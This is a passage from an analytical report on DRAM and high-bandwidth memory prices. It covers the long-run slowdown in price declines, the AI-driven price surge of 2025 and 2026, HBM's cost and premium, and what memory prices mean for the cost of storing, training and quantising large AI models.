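The starting year matters as much as the last one. Prices nearly doubled during 2009, so a series that starts in January 2010 starts near a peak. Starting a year earlier lowers the annual rate of decline to April 2025 from 15% to 11%. Over periods of more than ten years, the rates range from 7% to 15%, all less than half the earlier rate. The slowdown is therefore real, but its size is too uncertain to quote to the nearest percentage point. A line fitted through all the prices would depend less on the two end points,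 but it would still depend on the years covered.

### The claim that the price has been flat for a decade

Dayo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DRAM's cost per byte had been flat for over a decade, and that this is why memory has come to dominate the cost of servers. They also saw no industry plan that would significantly lower the cost per byte within five years. But manufacturing cost was still falling, as described in the previous section, and so were the prices buyers paid, at least until 2025.

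On Newegg, $49.99 bought 8 GB of memory in April 2015 and 32 GB in April 2025. The retail price per gigabyte therefore fell by three quarters in ten years, an average of 13% a year, even before adjusting for inflation. It halved in the first year, when $49.99 came to buy 16 GB, and then fell by an average of only 7% a year.

Before that, the price had changed little overall for almost nine years. A gigabyte cost $3.75 in November 2012 and $3.99 in July 2021, though the price fell below $3 and rose to almost $10 in between. Dayo and colleagues' claim of a plateau would have been nearly right in 2021, but it was wrong by the time they made it. Li and colleagues' statement that DRAM costs had stagnated for 15 years was also wrong, because the retail price fell by a factor of 12 between January 2010 and April 2025.

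Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte of DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its starting level from 2022 to 2025, or about 17% a year. The figure matches the ratio of prices in two advertisements in the appendix, one for 32 GB at $92.99 in January 2022 and one for 32 GB at $49.99 in April 2025. Starting from the December 2021 advertisement would give a ratio of 0.59, and starting from the March 2022 one would give 0.50. The price clearly fell, but two advertisements can't establish the rate to two digits. April 2025 was also close to the bottom of the market. I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* reports that contract prices for most products began rising again in that quarter.

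Patel and colleagues give figures that support both sides of the dispute. They write that the price of DRAM fell tenfold in the ten years to 2024, twice as long as such a fall used to take. They also write that 16Gb chips sold for around $3 per gigabyte when they were new, eight years before the article, and for around $3 again in 2024. A tenfold fall over a decade averages 21% a year. If the price did not change in the last eight years, the entire fall must have happened in the first two.

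The retail prices are somewhere between these statements. The price of a gigabyte was $8.75 in September 2014, $2.81 in June 2016 and $1.56 in July 2024, so it fell by a factor of 5.6 over the decade and by 44% in the last eight years. The July 2024 figure corrects an apparent error in McCallum's list, which has $3.12 because the $99.99 price of two 32 GB modules was divided by 32 GB instead of 64. The uncorrected figure would suggest that the price was the same in July 2024 as in April 2016.

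Consumer module prices may not be a good guide to the price of server memory, which is what concerns Dayo and colleagues. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, puts the 2018 peak for server memory at $1.00 per gigabit and the price of a 64 GB server module in the third quarter of 2025 at $255. That is about 50 cents per gigabit, half the 2018 peak. Starting the comparison at a peak overstates the long-run decline, but prices had already begun to rise again by the third quarter of 2025, which has the opposite effect.

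The retail price of memory can also fall faster than its cost. Samsung's density gains could have lowered the cost per bit by at most 12% a year, even if wafers had not become more expensive, but retail prices fell by 13% a year from 2015 to 2025. Part of that fall probably came out of the profits of manufacturers and shops, which can't shrink indefinitely.

### Why prices swing

Demand for memory can change within months, but a new factory takes years to plan, build and equip. Makers can get more bits sooner by moving existing factories to a new node, but a node adds only 20% to 40% more bits, and the conversion takes a year or more. So when demand jumps, supply hardly changes at first, and the price rises until enough buyers give up or make do with less. When demand falls, the factories are already paid for, so makers keep running them and the price drops towards the cost of production.

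Small changes in supply can go with large changes in price. IC Insights reported that the number of bits sold grew by 40% in 2016 while the price fell by 34%, and grew by 20% in 2017 while the price rose by 47%. The firm found a correlation of −0.88 between the monthly price and the growth in bits from January 2017 to January 2018. It interpreted this as buyers reacting to high prices, and mentioned rumours that phone makers would put 4 GB instead of 5 GB in their next models. Slow growth in supply would produce the same correlation by pushing prices up, and thirteen months of data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

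Patel and colleagues argue that slow density growth has made shortages more painful, because costs no longer fall fast enough to offset the price increases. For example, suppose a shortage doubles the ratio of price to cost over two years. If cost falls by 33% a year, the price ends at 2 × 0.67² = 0.90 times its starting level, a 10% decrease. If cost falls by only 7% a year, the same shortage leaves the price at 2 × 0.93² = 1.73 times its starting level, a 73% increase.

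Prices also spiked when scaling was fast. IC Insights records a 45% rise in 1988. McCallum's list shows a sharper one in 1999, when the online shop of Crucial, a memory seller, raised the price of a 128-megabyte module from $111.14 in September to $300.59 in December. By the following April, Crucial was charging less per megabyte than before the rise. The spike of the late 2010s lasted much longer. A 16 GB kit cost $44.99 in June 2016, $115.99 in December 2017 and $44.99 again in July 2019. Two spikes with different causes prove little, but this is what one would expect if falling costs now end shortages more slowly than they used to.

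### The surge of 2025 and 2026

The current rise in memory prices began with older products, DDR4 and LPDDR4. According to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, manufacturers' decision to discontinue them caused shortages in the first half of 2025, and the price increases then spread to all general-purpose DRAM.

TrendForce, which surveys the memory market, publishes the change in contract prices each quarter. Its figures for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) can be compounded to give the total change. TrendForce reported an increase of 45–50% for the fourth quarter of 2025 and about 93–98% for the next quarter, the latter cited in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). In *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), TrendForce forecast an increase of 58–63% for the second quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *AI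 keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives an estimate for the third quarter and a forecast for the fourth.

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Multiple of the price in the third quarter of 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45–50% | 1.45–1.50 | Reported |
| First quarter of 2026 | +93–98% | 2.8–3.0 | Reported |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +58–63% | 4.4–4.8 | Forecast |
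| Third quarter of 2026 | +13–18% | 5.0–5.7 | Estimate |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% | 5.5–6.6 | Forecast |

Contract prices thus rose five- to sixfold in a year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a similar 5.5-fold rise in the contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Such a chip holds 2 GB, so the price per gigabyte rose from $4.35 to $24, which is more than the $19.50 per gigabyte that a consumer paid for a finished module in January 2010.

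The average price buyers paid rose a little less than quarterly contract prices. TrendForce's revenue figures imply that the industry took in about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts revenue for the same quarter of 2026 at $192.6 billion, 4.7 times as much. Unless makers shipped fewer bits than a year earlier, the average price per bit of DRAM can't have risen by more than that. The revenue total includes HBM, which has its own contracts, and memory sold under older agreements, whereas quarterly contract prices describe new deals.

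TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in 2027, but slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together these would raise prices by 8–31% over the year, to 5.9–8.6 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

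Forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong, even over a few months. TrendForce (2026) initially expected prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, raised this to 90–95% in early February, and later reported an increase of 93–98%. Prices ended up about a quarter higher than the first forecast implied.

Analysts also disagree about supply. TrendForce expects makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter of 2026 as they expand and move to newer nodes. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. A cut of that size across the whole market would be hard to reconcile with a price increase of only 10–15%, so the sources may mean the memory left for buyers without long-term agreements. Those agreements also hold down the official price figures, because their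 price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy.

### How much is due to density and how much to AI

Most analysts blame AI for the price surge. Ma and Patterson attribute it to unexpected demand and believe that ordinary DRAM will go back to getting cheaper in the long run. TrendForce reports that cloud companies have been buying memory for general-purpose servers as well as for AI accelerators. AI agents run partly on ordinary processors, which use standard DDR5 modules. TechRadar reports that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026 even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because sales of ordinary memory grew faster.

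TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their spending in 2025 was 100, memory would take 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. The 2027 projection seems doubtful because these companies may well buy less at such prices, but it shows how much of the demand comes from a few buyers.

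The timing also favours AI as the explanation. Density growth did not suddenly change in 2025, and a slowdown that began around 2010 can't by itself explain why prices rose fivefold in one year. Nor can cost, which Micron forecasts at only about 14% of revenue. Much of the rest is profit. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three large makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also forecasts that their free cash flow from DRAM in 2026 alone will be about 65% higher than in the whole previous decade.

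Prices have risen even for memory that nobody is trying to make denser. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) links the rapid growth of Nanya and Winbond, two small Taiwanese makers, to steep increases in DDR3 and DDR4 contract prices. In September 2026 an 8Gb (1 GB) DDR4 chip was priced at about $26, slightly more than DDR5 at $24 per gigabyte. Buyers with older machines need DDR4, and few factories still make it.

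The case for blaming slow density growth for high prices depends more on the supply of bits than on their cost. Patel and colleagues write that building factories is now the only way to increase the supply of DRAM. This is an overstatement, since new nodes still add bits, though slowly. If factories could raise their output per wafer by 41% a year, the rate at which chip capacity grew until 2000, they would make 56% more bits after two years than they can at 13% a year. That difference would matter a great deal in a market where prices rose when bit growth was 20% and fell steeply when it was 40%.

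Faster density growth would not necessarily have left the industry with more memory when AI demand arrived. Makers plan their output to match the demand they expect. In 2018, for example, all three aimed for about 20% more bits. With denser chips they would have needed fewer wafers, and would probably have built fewer factories. Once AI demand exceeded their forecasts, however, they could have raised output by converting existing factories instead of waiting for new ones. The slowdown therefore better explains how long the shortage lasts than why it began.

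Its effect on the price level is easier to see over a longer period. Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM, including HBM, was $1.90 per gigabit ($15.20 per gigabyte) in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares this with two extrapolations from the January 2010 retail price.

| Assumption | Price per GB in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Price falls 33% a year from January 2010 | $0.025 |
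| Price falls 15% a year from January 2010 | $1.32 |
| Counterpoint's actual average | $15.20 |

The present price of $15.20 is $13.88 above the slower trend, so the surge accounts for over 90% of the price in dollars. The slower trend had the larger proportional effect, making memory about 50 times as expensive as it would have been at the old rate, while the surge multiplied the price by a further 12. This twelvefold increase is larger than the five- to sixfold rise in contract prices because the average includes HBM and server memory, which cost more than cheap retail modules, and because prices had begun to rise before the third quarter of 2025.

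Density doesn't explain all of the 50-fold difference. Wafers also became more expensive, and the old trend might have ended for other reasons. But this part of the price would remain if demand for AI collapsed. Applying Micron's 14% to Counterpoint's average gives a manufacturing cost of roughly $2 per gigabyte. Competition could push the price down to about that level, as it has in past slumps, but only a cheaper way of making DRAM could bring it close to 2.5 cents.

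## What a gigabyte costs as high-bandwidth memory

A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside an AI chip, costs three to four times as much to make as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, mostly because HBM needs about three times the wafer area for the same number of bits. Buyers paid a similar or larger premium until 2025. The price of ordinary DRAM caught up in 2026, but forecasters expect HBM to become the more expensive of the two again in 2027.

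### Why HBM needs more silicon

HBM uses much the same memory cells as other DRAM, but each die has to send out far more data at once. According to Patel and colleagues, an HBM die has 256 data connections, compared with 16 on a low-power LPDDR chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by Micron's HBM architect Raghu Sreeramaneni, gives data rates of 256 gigabytes per second for an HBM3E die and about 8 for a DDR5 die.

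To reach such speeds, designers divide the die into many banks, blocks of cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. The additional banks need more data paths and power wiring. The die also needs room for through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack. More than 1,200 signals travel through them, and Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung at least doubled the number of TSVs from HBM3E to HBM4.

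Sreeramaneni says HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, while Patel and colleagues gave a twofold difference in die size in 2024. Part of the gap between these figures comes from the base die at the bottom of the stack, which makers also cut from DRAM wafers up to HBM3E. If the base die is as large as the others, a stack with 12 memory dies uses the silicon of 13, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.2. The rest could come from dies lost in manufacturing or from an increase in HBM die size.

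Sreeramaneni based the threefold ratio on HBM3E and said it rises with each generation. *Why AI Is Making Your RAM More Expensive*, by the blogger adlrocha, cites a newer estimate from Dylan Patel that HBM reduces bit density by a factor of three to four. A twofold estimate therefore now looks too low for the whole penalty.

### Stacking, testing and the base die

One faulty die or connection can ruin a stack, so losses compound as dies are added. If 99% of dies survive stacking, about 89% of 12-die stacks work, but if 97% survive, only about 69% do. Patel and colleagues describe yields as relatively low because makers have to align eight or more dies, each with thousands of connections.

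HBM dies have to meet stricter electrical and thermal requirements than ordinary DRAM dies. Webb explains in *Five Fun HBM Facts* that the memory maker or its contractor stacks, packages and tests the HBM as a unit before another company mounts it beside a processor. The price of HBM therefore includes the cost of stacking, but not the cost of mounting the stack beside the processor.

The base die passes data between the memory dies and the processor. For HBM4, Samsung makes it on SF4, an advanced process for logic chips, while SK hynix uses TSMC's older N12 process and Micron makes its own base die. Ahmad and colleagues write that SF4 costs more than either alternative. In return for the higher cost, Samsung's stack runs its interface at 0.75 volts instead of 1.1 and transfers up to 3.3 terabytes per second. The base die can also run many tests on the memory above it, which helps engineers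 find faults earlier.

The bank UBS estimated that Micron's ordinary DRAM cost $1.57 per gigabyte to make in early 2025 and $1.30 in February 2026, while its HBM cost around $5 (宪瑞, 2026, *1GB内存成本不到7块*). By these estimates, HBM was 3.2 times as expensive to make as ordinary DRAM in early 2025 and 3.8 times a year later. Webb gives a ratio of about 4 for HBM3 to DDR5, or 3.5 in Webb's own model, and TechInsights puts HBM's cost at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM.

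As a rough estimate, silicon accounts for at most $3.90 of the $5 (3 × $1.30) if HBM needs three times the silicon and its wafers cost the same to process. That leaves at least $1.10 for the TSVs, the base die, stacking and additional tests.

UBS expects HBM's cost to rise to $6.51 by the end of 2027 and that of ordinary DRAM to fall to $0.96, which would raise the ratio to almost 7. That ratio seems too high because it assumes that the cost of ordinary DRAM will fall by about 15% a year, roughly twice as fast as Micron has recently reported. At 7% a year, ordinary DRAM would cost about $1.27 and the ratio would be about 5.

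### Denser dies and taller stacks

The capacity of an HBM stack has grown much faster than the capacity of the dies in it. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Dies per stack | GB per die | GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
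| HBM4 | 2026 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

From 2013 to 2026, capacity per stack rose 16-fold, or 24% a year. Capacity per die rose fourfold, from 1 to 4 gigabytes, and so did the number of dies per stack, from 4 to 16. Each grew by 11% a year.

In the early years, capacity per stack grew more from taller stacks than from higher-capacity dies. Between 2013 and 2019, stacks became three times as tall while capacity per die doubled. Since 2019, capacity per die has doubled again, but the maximum height has risen by only a third.

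Taller stacks do little to reduce the cost per gigabyte. A stack of 16 dies holds four times as much as a stack of four identical dies, but it also uses four times as many dies. It saves money only by spreading the cost of the base die over more memory. The 11% growth in capacity per die is therefore a better guide to cost than the 24% growth in stack capacity. Density may have grown more slowly than capacity per die, since Sreeramaneni includes die size among the things that increase with each generation.

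Products often hold less than the maximum. The HBM4 stack that Samsung presented in 2026 has 12 dies of 3 gigabytes each, or 36 gigabytes. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker, August 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia is adopting an 8-die version of HBM4 for its Rubin processors in place of the 12-die one, because memory is scarce. The same number of dies then makes 1.5 times as many stacks. With 3-gigabyte dies, each stack would hold 24 gigabytes, the same as the largest HBM2E stack of 2019. Nvidia can equip more processors without losing bandwidth per stack, but it gets no more memory in total, and each gigabyte needs 1.5 times as many base dies.

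### The premium before 2026

HBM prices are less certain than those of ordinary DRAM. Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices* notes that makers sell HBM under confidential contracts, with no public spot market, so published prices are analysts' estimates.

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. The premium was probably growing. Ma and Patterson show HBM's price per gigabyte rising 35% from 2023 to 2025, or 16% a year, and attribute the rise to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser dies. If DDR4's price fell steadily from 2022 to 2025, it dropped by about a third over the same two years, so the ratio between the two prices roughly doubled (1.35 ÷ 0.67 = 2.0). But the HBM prices come from a Citi Research report published in 2024, so the 2025 price was probably a forecast, and the DDR4 prices are retail.

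Buyers accept the premium because they need bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's approximate comparison, a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack transfers 1,638 gigabytes per second and a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module transfers 51. HBM provides about 43 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity. Even at three times the price per gigabyte, HBM costs about a fourteenth as much per unit of bandwidth.

### How the 2026 surge removed the premium

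The estimates of HBM's premium published in 2026 seem to contradict each other:

| Date of estimate | HBM price per GB relative to ordinary DRAM | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | At least 3× | Patel and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | About 6× | Webb |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About the same | TechInsights |
| August 2026 | About 5× | Tom's Hardware |

The UBS estimates help explain the differences. Micron's price for ordinary DRAM was $2.60 to $2.90 per gigabyte before the surge, $6.50 in February 2026 and $13.34 in August, while its HBM price hardly changed. 宪瑞's article does not give that HBM price, but it can be estimated from a margin. TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026) reports that the chairman of SK Group, SK hynix's parent, put margins at around 60% for HBM and 80% for standard memory. With a cost of $5 per gigabyte and a margin of 60%, HBM would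 sell for $12.50 per gigabyte (5 ÷ 0.4).

At that price, HBM was 4.3 to 4.8 times as expensive as ordinary DRAM in mid-2025 and 1.9 times as expensive in February 2026. By August it was slightly cheaper than ordinary DRAM. The $12.50 is a rough figure because it applies one company's margin to another's costs, but it supports TechInsights' finding of near parity. The fivefold premium reported by Tom's Hardware matches mid-2025 prices but was out of date when it was published.

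Webb's sixfold premium is also hard to reconcile with Webb's other figures, which put HBM at 11% of bits and 20% of revenue. If both are shares of all DRAM, HBM brought in only about twice as much revenue per bit as other DRAM ((20 ÷ 11) ÷ (80 ÷ 89) = 2.0). The figures may describe different periods, and Webb warns that prices were changing wildly.

HBM4 cost less per gigabyte than DDR5 under newly negotiated contracts, a reversal of HBM's earlier premium. Kwon (2026), in *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*, reports that the research firm Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $4 to $5 per gigabit in 2027, about double its 2026 price. That implies a 2026 price of $16 to $20 per gigabyte, 17% to 33% below the $24 contract price of DDR5 chips in September.

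HBM prices did not surge with ordinary DRAM prices because makers sell HBM further in advance. Kwon explains that they usually set HBM prices once a year but negotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that Micron had finished allocating its 2026 HBM supply by the fourth quarter of 2025, before the largest increases in DRAM prices.

The new annual contracts should restore some of HBM's premium over ordinary DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes. Bernstein's range works out to $32 to $40 per gigabyte, and UBS expects Micron's HBM to reach $29.61 per gigabyte by the end of the year. UBS also expects ordinary DRAM to cost $18.39 per gigabyte by then. At that price, TrendForce's range would make HBM 1.3 to 2.4 times as expensive as ordinary DRAM, which is still below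 the 2024 premium.

Samsung and SK hynix have already agreed on 2027 prices with their main HBM customers, according to Kwon. Rising prices for ordinary DRAM removed HBM's premium in 2026, so a fall in those prices during 2027 would increase it again.

### How HBM reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM

The same factories make HBM and ordinary DRAM. At Micron's ratio of three to one, a wafer moved from DDR5 to HBM produces a third as many gigabytes. HBM makes up 11% of bits, so it takes up about 27% of the wafer area (0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.89)). Webb expects HBM to reach about 20% of bits within four years, which would take up 43% of the area.

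Without new factories, growth in HBM can cancel out the gains from denser chips. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory, of which 11 are HBM and 89 are ordinary DRAM. Each unit of HBM takes up the wafer space of three ordinary units, so the same wafers could hold 122 units of ordinary DRAM (3 × 11 + 89). A 13% increase in density, the recent annual rate, raises that to 138. Bernstein expects HBM shipments to grow by about 50% in 2027, which in this example means 16.5 units of HBM, taking up the space of 49.5 ordinary units. That leaves room for about 88 units of ordinary DRAM, slightly fewer than the original 89.

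Digital Citizen's *General Purpose DRAM Could Remain More Profitable Than HBM for Micron* estimates that Micron's HBM shipments rise from 0.1 exabytes per quarter in early 2025 to 0.43 in late 2027. At three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM given up per gigabyte of HBM, the additional 0.33 exabytes displace about 1 exabyte of ordinary DRAM each quarter, enough for over 15 million 64-gigabyte server modules.

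HBM's growing need for silicon reduced the supply of other memory, and Tom's Hardware gives this as the reason for 2026's record PC memory prices. But that need grew over several years, whereas contract prices rose five- to sixfold in one year. By mid-2026, makers had also begun to give more of their capacity to ordinary server memory. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes Korean reports that SK hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4. *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix were giving flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory while still making the HBM they had promised to customers.

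Profit per wafer explains the change. The next table compares the gross profit from 1 gigabyte of HBM with the gross profit from 3 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which would take up the same wafer area. It uses the UBS figures, the estimated HBM price of $12.50 for the first two dates, and February's $1.30 as the cost of ordinary DRAM in August 2026.

| Date | 1 GB of HBM | 3 GB of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
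| Mid-2025 | $7.50 | $3.10–4.00 |
| August 2026 | $7.50 | $36 |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | $23 | $52 |

In mid-2025, HBM earned about twice as much as ordinary DRAM from the same amount of silicon. Naji's *Total Recall* attributes memory makers' move towards HBM to its higher revenue and profit per wafer. A year later, ordinary DRAM earned almost five times as much as HBM.

Makers still have reasons to produce HBM. They have contracts to fulfil, and TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, notes that AI servers need both kinds of memory. If Micron shipped only the more profitable kind, its customers might have to delay their servers, which would eventually reduce Micron's sales.

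Even at the higher prices forecast for 2027, HBM would be a less profitable use of a wafer than ordinary DRAM. With ordinary DRAM at $18.39 per gigabyte, HBM would have to sell for about $59 per gigabyte to match its profit, well above the top of TrendForce's range. With HBM at $29.61, ordinary DRAM would have to fall below about $8.70, less than half the price UBS expects, before HBM became more profitable.

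## Memory cost per model parameter

Storing one copy of a trillion-parameter AI model at 8 bits per parameter takes about $24,000 of ordinary DRAM at September 2026 contract prices. In 2024 the same memory cost about $3,000. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts the cost by three quarters, the same reduction as 8.5 years of prices falling 15% a year. Some of the largest open models already have most of their parameters stored in 4 bits, so that saving can't be repeated for them.

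### The formula and a worked example

A parameter is one of the learned numbers that make up a model. The cost of holding it in memory is

memory cost per parameter = bytes per parameter × price per byte × number of copies held

A company needs one copy of the model's parameters for each group of chips that runs the model independently. A model split across eight chips still counts as one copy.

A parameter takes one byte at 8 bits, so storing a billion parameters costs the same as a gigabyte of memory. A trillion parameters take 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The next table shows the price of the memory needed to store one copy. The 2024 price is the $3 per gigabyte given by Patel and colleagues, and the mid-2025 HBM price is the previous section's estimate. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports an average 2026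 HBM price of $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.36 per gigabyte.

| Memory | Price per GB | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, 2024 | $3 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Ordinary DRAM, September 2026 | $24 | $48,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| HBM, mid-2025 (estimate) | $12.50 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $6,250 |
| HBM, 2026 average | $13.36 | $26,700 | $13,400 | $6,700 |
| HBM4, 2027 (forecast) | $24–44 | $48,000–88,000 | $24,000–44,000 | $12,000–22,000 |

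HBM looks cheaper than ordinary DRAM in 2026 because makers and buyers agreed on most HBM prices in advance. TrendForce expects the HBM average to reach $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, or $29.60 per gigabyte, which would raise the cost of memory for the 8-bit model to $29,600.

These figures use decimal gigabytes. In binary ones, the 8-bit model would take up 931 GB and cost 7% less than the table shows.

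Small buyers pay more than contract prices. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found 512 GB of server memory on sale for $23,811, up from $4,200 before the surge. Two such sets, enough for the 8-bit model, rose from $8,400 to about $47,600. Consumer memory is cheaper per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists 128 GB of DDR5 at $3,399, or about $27 per gigabyte, but ordinary PCs can't hold a terabyte of it.

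### Memory for training

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. For each parameter, the chips also hold a gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameter, and the running averages that the optimiser (the procedure making the adjustments) uses to smooth out successive gradients. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds up the bytes for Adam, a widely used optimiser:

- Parameter at 16 bits: 2 bytes
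- Gradient at 16 bits: 2 bytes
- More precise "master" copy of the parameter at 32 bits: 4 bytes
- Two running averages at 32 bits: 8 bytes

Each parameter takes 16 bytes in total, so a trillion parameters need 16,000 GB. That much HBM would cost about $214,000 at the 2026 average price and $384,000 to $704,000 at the prices forecast for HBM4 in 2027. Splitting the data across more chips reduces the amount each chip holds but not the total.

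Newer methods need less memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that storing the two averages at 16 bits halves their size, which brings the total to 12 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) gives 10 bytes for a similar setup, apparently because it does not count the 16-bit working copy of the parameter. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total to 7 bytes by compressing the averages to 8 bits and storing the master copy more compactly, or to 5 bytes if each gradient is also discarded as soon as the optimiser has used it.

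| Training method | Bytes per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | Cost at the 2026 HBM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 16 | 16,000 GB | $214,000 |
| Averages at 16 bits | 12 | 12,000 GB | $160,000 |
| FlashOptim | 7 | 7,000 GB | $94,000 |
| FlashOptim, gradients discarded early | 5 | 5,000 GB | $67,000 |

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured no loss of quality on standard vision and language tests. In one test, they finetuned (further trained) a finished model with 8 billion parameters, so it's less certain that the method works as well when training a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

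Training with 8-bit arithmetic saves little of this memory. According to the Megatron Core paper, the conventional approach adds an 8-bit copy of each parameter to the 32-bit and 16-bit copies, which would raise the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 17. The paper's own method drops the 16-bit copy, for a total of 15 bytes. The larger saving is in activations, the intermediate results that training also has to store, which these totals exclude. Storing activations in 8 bits frees about 16 GB on each chip when training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

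### How long a tenfold price fall would take

If the price falls by a fraction r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = ln(10) ÷ −ln(1 − r)

The table applies this to the four rates from the section on prices: 33% in earlier decades, 15% and 12% measured from 2010, and 3% from 2012 to 2017. The third column starts from the $24,000 cost of holding the 8-bit model in ordinary DRAM.

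| Annual price fall | Years to a tenfold fall | Cost of the model after ten years | Years to a fourfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5.7 | $440 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 14.2 | $4,700 | 8.5 |
| 12% | 18.0 | $6,700 | 10.8 |
| 3% | 75.6 | $17,700 | 45.5 |

The 3% rate comes from a period that ended with a price spike, so 76 years is not a realistic forecast. The starting price is also unusually high. If ordinary DRAM returned to $3 per gigabyte, the cost would fall eightfold. That would take almost 13 years at 15% a year, but a slump could cause it much sooner.

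After such a slump, further price falls would depend on manufacturing cost. At UBS's estimate of $1.30 per gigabyte for Micron's ordinary DRAM, the 8-bit model's memory costs $1,300 to make. If that cost falls by 7% a year, the middle of Micron's recent range, it will be about $630 in ten years. The $440 in the first row is lower than that, so even from today's inflated prices, memory prices could fall by 33% a year for a decade only if manufacturing costs fell faster than they do now. At 7% a year, manufacturing costs take 32 years to fall tenfold.

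Prices may not start falling for some time. TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM, described earlier, show no fall in 2027. The research firm Omdia expects HBM prices to fall from 2030, after new factories open in 2028 and 2029, according to *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수"* (황, 2026). If HBM prices then fell 15% a year, the tenfold fall would be complete in 2044.

### Lower precision as a substitute for cheaper memory

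Quantisation, which reduces the number of bits per parameter, lowers memory cost even if the price of memory stays the same. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost per parameter by three quarters. Falling memory prices would take 3.5 years to produce the same saving at 33% a year, or 8.5 years at 15%.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe a quantisation method that compresses a trained model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per parameter in a few hours of GPU time, with minimal loss of accuracy. Below 3 bits, the losses grow quickly. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 46.7 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. In the "mixed" rows, some parts of the model get more bits than others.

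| Average bits in the compressed parts | Memory (GB) | Average score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| 2.5, mixed | 16.1 | 68.4 | 58.2 |
| 2, mixed | 13.1 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| 2, uniform | 13.1 | 58.7 | 42.8 |

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. At 3 bits, the model keeps 93% of its advantage over guessing, but at a uniform 2 bits it keeps only 42%. Distributing the bits better raises the 2-bit figure to 59%, which is still a large loss for a third less memory than at 3 bits. Going from 16 bits to 3 should cut memory by a factor of 5.3, but the measured factor is 5.0.

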